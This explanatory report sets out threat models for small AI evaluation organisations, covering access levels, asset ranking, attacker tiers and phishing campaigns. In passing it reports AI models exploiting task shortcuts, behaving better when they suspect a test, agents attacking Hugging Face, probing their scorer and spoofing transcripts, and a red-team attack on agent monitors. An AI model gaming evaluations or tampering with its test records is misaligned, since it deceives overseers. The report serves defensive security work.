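# Threat models for small AI safety organisations that hold sensitive model access or findings

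## What these organisations do and what a threat model is

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Outside organisations test those models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, often before the public can use them. These independent testers are called evaluators, or third-party assessors, and the company that trains a model and grants access to it is called the developer. Many evaluators are nonprofits with a few dozen staff or fewer, but they hold logins to unreleased models, unpublished test results and confidential details of how developers work. Criminals, rival companies and governments all have reasons to want these. A threat model is a written account of what such a group has to protect, from whom, how it could lose it, and what it does to address each of those risks.

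### The evaluators

METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a human would need, that an AI system should complete at a given rate of success. Estimating it requires human judgment as well as calculation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 initially scored about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them.

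METR also assesses whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning text, and non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote the public version after the developers had approved what it could disclose. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant volume of free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use.

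Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that investigates incidents and builds open tools for studying how AI models behave. Irregular is a company that focuses on cybersecurity tests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Irregular ran the May 2026 test in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies, and was involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

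Developers use evaluators to confirm that their own tests are sound, check their safety claims by independent methods, and fill gaps in their own capacity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, attributes this list to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So evaluators examine the material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. They therefore know things that nobody else outside the company knows. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic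 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and competitors can learn from that statement that METR has seen information worth stealing.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access, which are what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper defines three access levels based on what the evaluator can do and what it is told.

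At AL1 (black-box access with minimal information), the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its responses. METR's time horizon needs little more than this, since the system attempts tasks and METR scores the results. Black-box access sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Apollo relied on it when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In Apollo's test, the model understood that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but this is less reassuring because, according to OpenAI, its reasoning in 52% of those samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), against 0% in the comparison runs.

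AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator sees or adjusts some of the model's internals, such as its log-probabilities, which are the scores it gives to each possible next word. These yield steadier estimates of ability than sampled answers do. Editing a model's reasoning mid-task fits best at this level. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Apollo and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 model. Deleting passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be under test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

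AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It covers the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), its gradients (which show how changes inside it would alter the output) and the ability to train it further. Steering tests need this level of access. In one, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness of testing in two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic ran that experiment itself, but Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool.

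The o3 result explains much of the demand for deeper access. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer to a black-box evaluator than it is, and its written reasoning does not always reveal the suspicion. Anthropic's probes of Mythos Preview's internals found unstated awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated it in 0.8%. Apollo tests models and has an interest in wider access, but these measurements came from developers' own work or from joint work with them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a separate argument about timing, citing the 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before the final version of a model existed, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

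For a threat model, the AL number is only a rough guide. An evaluator with plain black-box access may be querying a "helpful-only" model, one that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and a thief who took over that login could use it to plan a cyberattack. At the other end of the scale, definitions differ on what AL3 includes. Hurel and colleagues count the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use some white-box tools through a controlled interface without ever receiving the weights. An account on such an interface is much easier to guard than a copy of the weights.

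### What changed in autumn 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI said that outside testers worked on early versions of its models before release. Evaluators generally worked from their own offices. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a METR team, which has six members according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models.

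The terms vary considerably. Apollo Research sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of all four at length. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

| Evaluator and host | People and time | What the staff can reach | Notable limits |
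|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools, on Anthropic's equipment and premises | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Nothing from staff conversations goes into print unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
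| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | The first phase covers that one run |
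| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are narrow and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

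Even by the critics' account, these groups hold more material than they did a year earlier. Much of the new material stays on the developer's machines (whether it should is disputed), but staff leave work knowing what they have read and whom they have talked to. At some point they also write a draft containing passages the developer will later ask them to cut. An attacker who cannot get into OpenAI or Anthropic may find it easier to get into the private email account of one of a dozen people whose employers have announced the project.

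### The questions in a threat model

A threat model is a set of answers to five questions. What does the group hold that someone could steal, expose or tamper with? Who would want to, and with what skill and money? What route would they take? What will the group do about it? What remaining risk does the group knowingly accept?

Suppose a woman cycles to the railway station and leaves her £500 bicycle there all day. The most likely thief is an opportunist with bolt cutters. A crew with an angle grinder and a van is possible, but they have more valuable things to steal. The opportunist could cut the lock at the station or take the bicycle at night from her unlocked garden shed, so she buys a better lock for the station and a padlock for the shed. No lock she is willing to carry would stop an angle grinder, so she insures the bicycle and accepts the remaining risk.

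Asking about routes revealed the shed, which was the worst gap and the cheapest to close. Writing down the accepted risk keeps her from spending money on a second heavy lock that would not stop the crew either. The answers also go out of date. If she replaces the bicycle with one worth £4,000, the crew with the van becomes a realistic threat, even though the station and the lock are the same. Evaluators that took on embedded work in autumn 2026 are in roughly this position.

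An evaluator might begin its threat model with its login to an unreleased model. A criminal would want the login for free computing, and a foreign intelligence service would want it to see what the developer has built. Either could send a researcher to a fake login page, so the evaluator issues login devices that do not work on fake pages. It accepts that it could not stop a state agency that had a researcher's unlocked laptop. A full threat model repeats this analysis for each sensitive item the organisation holds. The RUSI study's seven categories of risk, from model theft to access that continues after the project ends, can serve as a checklist.

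### Basic vocabulary

A credential is anything that proves to a computer who someone is, such as a password or a one-time code. An API key is a credential for programs: a secret string that lets anyone who has it use a model or service as if they were the account's owner. Phishing is tricking someone into giving up a password, a login code or access to an account. In OAuth consent phishing, the attacker persuades the victim to authorise an outside app to read the account. The attacker does not need a password, and the app keeps its access even after the victim changes their password. A hardware security key is a small physical login device built to the FIDO2 standard. It defeats fake login pages because it will not work on them, but it does not protect against a consent request on the genuine site.

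Spyware is software that secretly reads what is on a phone or computer. Companies sell mercenary spyware, such as Pegasus, Predator and Graphite, to governments. Some of it infects devices through zero-click attacks, which require no action from the victim, so careful habits do not stop it. A state-backed attacker is a government agency, or a contractor working for one, that breaks into systems or accounts.

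The test environment, or sandbox, is the set of isolated computers on which evaluators run and examine a model. An information barrier is a rule, enforced by software, that only the people working on a project can access its data. For example, METR's researchers can open transcripts only from models they are authorised to see, according to its February account of how it protects confidential information (METR, 2026). METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, and most services admit only devices that METR has approved in advance.

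### Why large-company advice fits badly

METR's list shows that a small evaluator can run some of the controls a large company would. But corporate security advice is written for companies with a department that watches for alarms, a company-owned computer on every desk, and staff who expect to ask permission before they install software. An evaluator may have one or two people responsible for security, and they may have other jobs as well. Its researchers use personal phones, set up servers when an experiment needs one, and share code and findings with strangers because that is how their field makes progress.

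In March 2026, a month after METR published its list of controls, attackers stole one of its API keys. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a researcher running AI agents on a personal cloud server had exposed the key by accident. METR's rules for its own computers evidently did not prevent the theft. Two signs that would normally alert a company also did not alert METR. It was not paying for the tokens, so it received no bill that would have revealed the extra use, and its staff were used to strange error messages because large tests of unreleased models routinely produce them. In its August security update, METR (2026) said it believed the thieves had reached no sensitive information, but it treated the theft as a near-miss and increased its spending on security.

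Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. Developers grant most access voluntarily and can decline to extend it. For example, Transluce may ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An evaluator that suffers a security breach could lose the access its work depends on. This gives evaluators a strong reason to take security seriously, but it also tempts them to promise developers more protection than a small staff can maintain, or to say little when something goes wrong.

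## Listing what the organisation holds and ranking it by harm

An evaluator making its first inventory can borrow the categories in METR's August security update (2026). The update sorts everything METR handles into four groups, from least to most sensitive, and lists data and credentials separately in two of them.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released | None |
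| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | API keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include hidden reasoning | API keys that open hidden reasoning, unreleased models, or models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Developers' trade secrets and business information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

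METR keeps the two upper categories behind information barriers and leaves the two lower ones fairly open, so that researchers working on public models lose little time to security. It calls the scheme simplified, and the reason is clear from the borderline cases. A public model used under an agreement that its developer will not store prompts stays in the generic category. The same model moves up to the sensitive category if its safeguards are switched off, as does a model whose use a government restricts. An inventory that records only model names will therefore put some models in the wrong category.

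### Why keys and data need separate lines

Someone who copies an API key can keep producing new transcripts, in the evaluator's name and from its allowance, until a person notices and revokes the key. Someone who copies a transcript gets only that transcript, but nobody can revoke it.

Keys that look alike can give very different access, so the inventory should record which models each key reaches, who created it and where copies of it are stored. Some copies may be on another company's computers. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a breach at Comet, whose Opik platform helps companies test their AI applications. In October 2026 an intruder used an ordinary key from an inactive account, and a flaw in Opik's settings, to obtain 29 keys. An evaluator that pastes a key into such a tool, even for an afternoon's trial, has created another copy that belongs in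 the inventory but probably won't be recorded there.

Listing data separately from keys helps to catch misfiling. In 2026, METR discovered that a database meant for generic data also held some sensitive model output, which a bug in a public tool had made accessible to outsiders. Perfect control over the sensitive keys would not have prevented this exposure, because the output was in the wrong database.

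METR's scheme lists no credentials under its most sensitive category, which includes trade secrets and incident reports. In a small organisation, the ordinary staff logins to email, chat and shared documents give access to that material, so they belong on the organisation's list too.

### What the list tends to miss

Much of what an evaluator holds is in notebooks, calendars, half-written documents and people's heads, but people usually start an inventory with servers and databases.

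Held-out test questions are an example. An evaluator keeps them private so that no developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a leak makes every later score doubtful. A leak would do more harm to an evaluator that reuses one private set of questions for years than to METR, which makes its own tasks and methods widely available to its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. The scoring code, which decides whether an answer counts as a success, needs its own entry in the list because a model under test can gain from reading it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents in the July 2026 attack apparently aimed to learn how the scorer for their test worked.

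Evaluators also accumulate vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet. According to a METR summary, a member of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, with the company's cooperation, and found several new weaknesses. Until the developer fixes such weaknesses, an attacker could use the tester's notes to get past its monitoring. Results about hazardous capabilities may stay dangerous even after the developer corrects the model, because a transcript in which the model gave accurate help with a weapon would still be useful to a criminal.

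Notes of conversations with a developer's employees can do more personal harm, because an employee who speaks frankly to an embedded assessor may be identifiable from a job title and a date, even if the notes don't name them.

Some facts are sensitive even if no file contains them. METR tells only the researchers directly involved which developer it is working with and when. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) also lists funding and policy work among the things staff must classify, and warns that small slips can give facts away. For example, the display outside a meeting room can show the meeting's name, and a researcher who confirms that METR does not have access to one model helps the listener work out which model it does have. Conjecture, an AI company, goes further in its *Information Hazard Policy*, which says that people who do not need to know should ideally not learn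 even how many secret projects exist.

Draft reports are easy to overlook because the organisation intends to publish them. Someone who stole one of the private reports behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could compare it with the published text and see what the developer had declined to disclose.

### What a finding is worth to traders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Google's parent company and Meta were already listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic's business is its models, so a serious finding about one of them could affect most of what its shareholders own. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

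Findings about risks less severe than extinction can also affect an AI company's share price. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a misbehaving model could cost shareholders money: lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. An evaluator may learn of such misbehaviour weeks before the public does.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model to improve security and alignment. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Someone with advance word of the delay might well have bet on a fall. This is weak evidence about evaluators' findings, since it is a single opening price, the announcement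 came from the company, and Amodei's post also dealt with staffing and regulation. But a thief does not need to know the direction, because they can buy options that pay out on a large move either way.

A release date can be worth money even to someone who trades no shares, because people can bet on it in prediction markets such as Polymarket. The Information reported that four accounts together made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. The bets do not prove that anyone had inside knowledge, but insider betting does occur. OpenAI fired an employee after finding that the person had used its confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential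 search data to win more than $1.2 million, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026).

Auditors are the closest parallel to evaluators, because they learn their clients' secrets to judge them. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covers a case at one of the largest accounting firms. After the Google case, *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (Debevoise, 2026) advised companies to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches and cybersecurity incidents. METR already warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside knowledge. An evaluator can mark every item in its inventory that a trader would pay for and record who has seen it. If a market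 price moves suspiciously before a report comes out, that record will help clear people who had not seen the information.

### The RUSI risk categories and matrix

METR's categories indicate how sensitive an item is. The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues deals with what could go wrong, and its seven risk categories are mostly about the developer's losses:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers to a great many queries.
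- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about a developer's training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data.
- **Jailbreak, or safety bypass:** someone tricks the model into ignoring its safety training and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.
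- **Credential compromise:** an attacker obtains an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** a login goes on working after the project ends, and an attacker uses it.

The study treats weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Its Access–Risk Matrix sets all eight against the types of access that an evaluator might have. A rating of HIGH means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. MED means that the access helps in a meaningful way, and LOW that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are five of the matrix's eight rows:

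| Type of access | HIGH | MED | LOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Jailbreak | Model theft, weaponisation, credential compromise, access persistence | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading its internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credential compromise | None |
| Changing its internals | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence | Model theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise | None |
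| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, credential compromise | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence | Model theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak |

Changing a model's internals has the most HIGH ratings, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest type of access. Most small evaluators will care more about the rows for querying a model and for evaluation results. Accidental exposure is only a LOW risk for querying, but it is the one HIGH risk for evaluation results. The main risk for an evaluator that only sends prompts and writes up the answers is therefore that it exposes the write-up by mistake. METR's misfiled database was a mistake of this kind.

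The ratings are expert judgments. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including some from AI developers. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their examples come mainly from elsewhere in the industry, and the LLaMA leak comes closest to a loss through an evaluator. Google, whose models evaluators test, supported the project, although the study includes the usual disclaimer that its views may not be Google's. They also count six types of access in the summary but seven in the chapter on the matrix.

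The bigger difficulty for a small organisation using the matrix to set priorities is that the ratings describe how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how much damage the attack does. The matrix has no column for harms such as an employee losing a job because an evaluator's notes leaked, or a trader profiting from a draft. It also omits falsified test results, because "manipulation" in the matrix means tampering with the model. It covers only risks that people cause or amplify, which leaves out models that misbehave on their own, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face two months after the matrix was published.

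### Ranking by three scores

An evaluator can rank its holdings by asking how much harm would follow if someone copied each item, how much would follow if someone altered or deleted it, and whether the evaluator could undo the loss.

The harm score runs from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means a few wasted days or some embarrassment, 2 means losing a developer's trust or having to withdraw a report, and 3 means serious harm to people outside the organisation. The recovery score runs from 1 to 3. A loss scores 1 if the evaluator can undo it within a day, 2 if the repair takes weeks or the harm fades by itself, and 3 if nothing can undo it.

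Multiply harm by recovery, once for copying and once for altering, and keep the larger result:

priority = max(harm if copied × recovery, harm if altered × recovery)

Using the larger result instead of the average prevents an item that would be disastrous to leak from ranking lower just because altering it would do little harm. The highest possible priority is 9.

Copying and altering differ mainly in how easily the harm can be undone. An evaluator can restore an altered file from a clean backup, but only if somebody notices the change. Noticing matters more for evaluators than for most organisations, because a model may tamper with the record of its own test. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. A leaked finding is easily noticed but cannot be taken back. An evaluator can revoke a stolen key in minutes, but thieves used METR's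 for three weeks before METR cut them off.

### A worked example

Fernhill is an invented evaluator with twelve staff: seven researchers, two engineers, a director, an operations manager and a policy specialist. One of the engineers spends half her time on security. Fernhill has access to the hidden reasoning of two unreleased models from two developers, one of which is listed on a stock exchange. Its only unpublished hazardous finding is that one of the models gives accurate help with making a pathogen when asked in a particular way, which its safeguards should prevent. Fernhill has told the developer, which is still working on a fix.

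The scores below are illustrative. Each recovery score belongs to the loss, copying or altering, that gives the higher priority.

| Item | Harm if copied | Harm if altered | Recovery | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazardous finding, with prompts and transcripts | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Notes of conversations with developers' employees | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Staff logins that open the finding or the notes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
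| Other transcripts with hidden reasoning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Draft report on the listed developer's model | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| API keys for the two unreleased models | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Held-out test questions and scoring code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Release dates of the two models | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Published reports and the website | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| API keys for public models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fernhill's API keys for the unreleased models rank sixth, although its engineer would probably have started with them because they look most like something a hacker would want. A thief needs time to get much out of a model through a key, so revoking it limits the loss. A thief with a researcher's login to the shared documents could copy the finding in a few minutes, and changing the password afterwards would not undo that. The login therefore gets the same harm score as the most sensitive item it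 gives access to.

Published reports are at the bottom of METR's scale but still score a 2. They are already public, so theft isn't a concern. However, someone who broke into the website could post a false finding about the listed developer and profit by trading its shares.

Some priorities are easy to lower. If staff keep names, job titles and dates out of their notes, the harm score for a leak falls from 3 to perhaps 2, and the priority from 9 to 6. An alert that reported unusual use of the sensitive keys within hours would cut the keys' recovery score to 1 and their priority to 2. Fernhill can do little to lower the finding's scores, so it can only reduce the number of people and machines that hold the finding.

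The scores are too coarse to rank items with similar priorities. Changing one score by a point can move an item's priority by as much as 3, so the difference between a 4 and a 6 means little. But no plausible change would bring the public-model keys level with the hazardous finding. Two people should score the list separately and then discuss the items they disagree on. If the policy specialist gives the draft report a 3 for copying and the engineer gives it a 1, one of them probably knows something about the developer or the contents that the other does not.

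The scores, like the rest of a threat model, go out of date. Once a developer releases its model, the release date is no longer sensitive, and Fernhill can remove it from the list. Once the other developer repairs its safeguards, the prompts in the hazardous finding will be of little use to an attacker, but the model's answers about the pathogen will remain just as dangerous, so they keep their score of 9.

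## Working out who would attack and with what resources

Fernhill's ranking shows how damaging each loss would be, but not who would try to steal each item. A criminal would want the API keys, which rank sixth, and might not realise that the top-ranked pathogen finding is worth stealing. A foreign intelligence officer would probably want the finding, the notes and the draft report, and might ignore the keys. Fernhill cannot guard everything equally well, so it needs to estimate how much effort each kind of attacker would put into attacking a twelve-person organisation.

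### Five tiers of attack

For that estimate, Fernhill can use the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. It groups attacks into five tiers, called operational capacities, by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, applies the tiers to research knowledge. This is closer to what evaluators hold, since few of them have a copy of a model's weights.

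| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
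| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

A tier describes an operation, so the same attackers can work at several tiers. A group that could spend $10 million on a defence ministry may give an evaluator one person for two weeks, which is an OC2 operation. Fernhill's engineer therefore needs to estimate how much a government would spend on Fernhill, which may be far less than it could spend.

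### Five kinds of attacker

The resources in this table follow the RAND examples where they exist. The other columns are judgments about what each attacker could do with an evaluator's holdings.

| Attacker | Motive | Resources | Patience | Likely first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Curiosity about unreleased models, and bragging | OC1, sometimes OC2 | Days | A key or login page that someone left exposed |
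| Criminals | Selling model access, extortion, trading on findings | OC2 to OC3 | Weeks | API keys |
| Competitors | Developers' methods and release dates | OC3 | Months | Current and former staff |
| State contractors | Data that an agency will buy | OC2 to OC3 for each job | Years, if the customer keeps asking | Staff email |
| State agencies | What foreign models can do, and how developers train them | OC4, rarely OC5 | Years | Staff email and phones, then the developer |

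Hobbyists can do harm without meaning to. A hobbyist who finds a way to query an unreleased model and posts a screenshot reveals to the developer's competitors that the model exists, and perhaps that its release is close. Secret models do attract unauthorised users, as Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026.

Criminals can resell the output from a stolen key while someone else pays for the usage. A key to a model without its usual safeguards should fetch a higher price, because some buyers want help that the public version refuses. Most criminals choose easy targets and may never learn who their victims are. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to obtain thousands of third parties' credentials in that time. Such a haul could easily include an evaluator's key. Criminals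 quickly give up on a well-secured server, but they will keep using a key that works, as those who stole from METR did.

A competitor that hacked an evaluator would risk a ruinous lawsuit, at least if the same courts could reach both, so getting secrets by talking to researchers would be safer. It could invite a researcher to give a talk, interview one for a job, or hire one. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, or getting secrets through people, as the most serious threat to research knowledge. They also thought that even an OC1 attacker could exploit a former employee. Secrets could also leak without an attacker. At an evaluator that works with two rival developers, as METR does, a tired researcher could forget where he learned something and pass one company's secret to the other.

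State agencies have the broadest interest. Evaluators' reports describe what an unreleased model can do, where its safeguards fail and sometimes how its developer works, all more concisely than the developer's own records. An embedded assessor may also have a login to the developer's systems. An agency could read the evaluator's email for a year just to learn who has such a login and when they use it.

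### What contractors charge

Agencies often pay private companies to hack for them, and the best evidence of what they pay comes from files leaked from I-Soon, a Shanghai company. An unknown person posted its marketing documents, target lists and staff messages online in February 2024. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis by a security company, says that I-Soon competed for low-value contracts from many Chinese agencies and that its staff complained about low pay. One document listed a fee of $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, and less for data from other ministries. A local government in south-west China paid under $15,000 for access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police, according to New York Times reporting carried by the Star Tribune.

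SentinelOne had not yet confirmed that the files were genuine, but three experts told the New York Times that they appeared to be. US prosecutors later described the same business, alleging in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* that I-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and public security ministries and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked. The ten defendants were still at large in March 2025, when the department announced the case in *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*.

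At those prices, all twelve of Fernhill's inboxes would cost an agency between $120,000 and $900,000. Even $900,000 is under the OC3 ceiling of $1 million and less than a tenth of an OC4 budget of $10 million. But an agency would rarely need all twelve. The inbox of one researcher on the pathogen project might contain the finding or a link to it, and would cost $75,000 at most. A government that paid $55,000 for a foreign ministry's economic data could afford that.

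The prices have limits as evidence. They are what customers paid, so they include I-Soon's profit, and they come from 2023 or earlier. They also reflect successes. I-Soon's customers paid for inboxes it had managed to open, and a well-defended inbox would take more attempts. A contractor that earns its fee only on success has a reason to try when

chance of success × fee > cost of the attempt

If an attempt costs $5,000 in staff time, the contractor breaks even on a $75,000 fee when about one attempt in fifteen succeeds. On a $10,000 fee, it needs one in two. Fernhill can therefore make the lower-fee jobs unprofitable without being impossible to break into. Ordinary defences reduce the odds of success. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the failure of a 2018 phishing attack on two US trade bodies partly to multi-factor login at one of them, although I-Soon also sold tools that could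 get around some forms of it.

The formula is less reassuring when an agency has asked for a particular victim, because the agency may keep asking. Chinese police officers told I-Soon to break into a Texas human rights organisation in July 2018 and again in June 2020, according to the indictment, and I-Soon's staff tried to hack the organisation's website in between. I-Soon also sometimes hacked a target first and looked for a buyer afterwards. In 2022 its employees took emails from the New York State Assembly, then tried to interest several state security offices in them. One employee broke into a university that was not on the target list, and his supervisor dismissed it as an accident. An evaluator could be hacked this way before any government had decided that evaluators matter.

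### Phishing of AI experts and think tanks

Proofpoint, an email security company, has documented two campaigns against people whose jobs resemble an evaluator's. Its *Security Brief* describes the first, from May 2024. An attacker used a free email account to write to fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation. The attacker wrote about an AI tool and asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". The email's attachment installed a program that recorded keystrokes and copied files.

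The software was a variant of an old and widely available tool, and almost all of the recipients' addresses appeared to be public. The attackers had put their effort into choosing the ten recipients. Proofpoint thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but was less sure who they were. The software contained traces of Chinese-language operators, but Proofpoint could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. Earlier campaigns with the same software had targeted a telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body, so the attackers did not specialise in AI targets.

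The attribution is firmer in the second case. In July and August 2025 a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 sent phishing emails to US government bodies, think tanks and academics who worked mainly on trade and relations with China. Some invited recipients to a closed-door briefing by the US-China Business Council. Others, which appeared to come from John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, asked for comments on a draft sanctions law. Policy researchers and evaluators receive genuine requests of this kind.

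A recipient who opened the linked files let TA415 control the computer through a remote-access feature of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* notes that the group needed no conventional malware and sent its traffic through services such as Google Sheets, probably to blend in. The method would work especially well at an evaluator, where half the staff may use the editor every day. According to US indictments, TA415 is a private contractor in Chengdu, and it has had business dealings with I-Soon.

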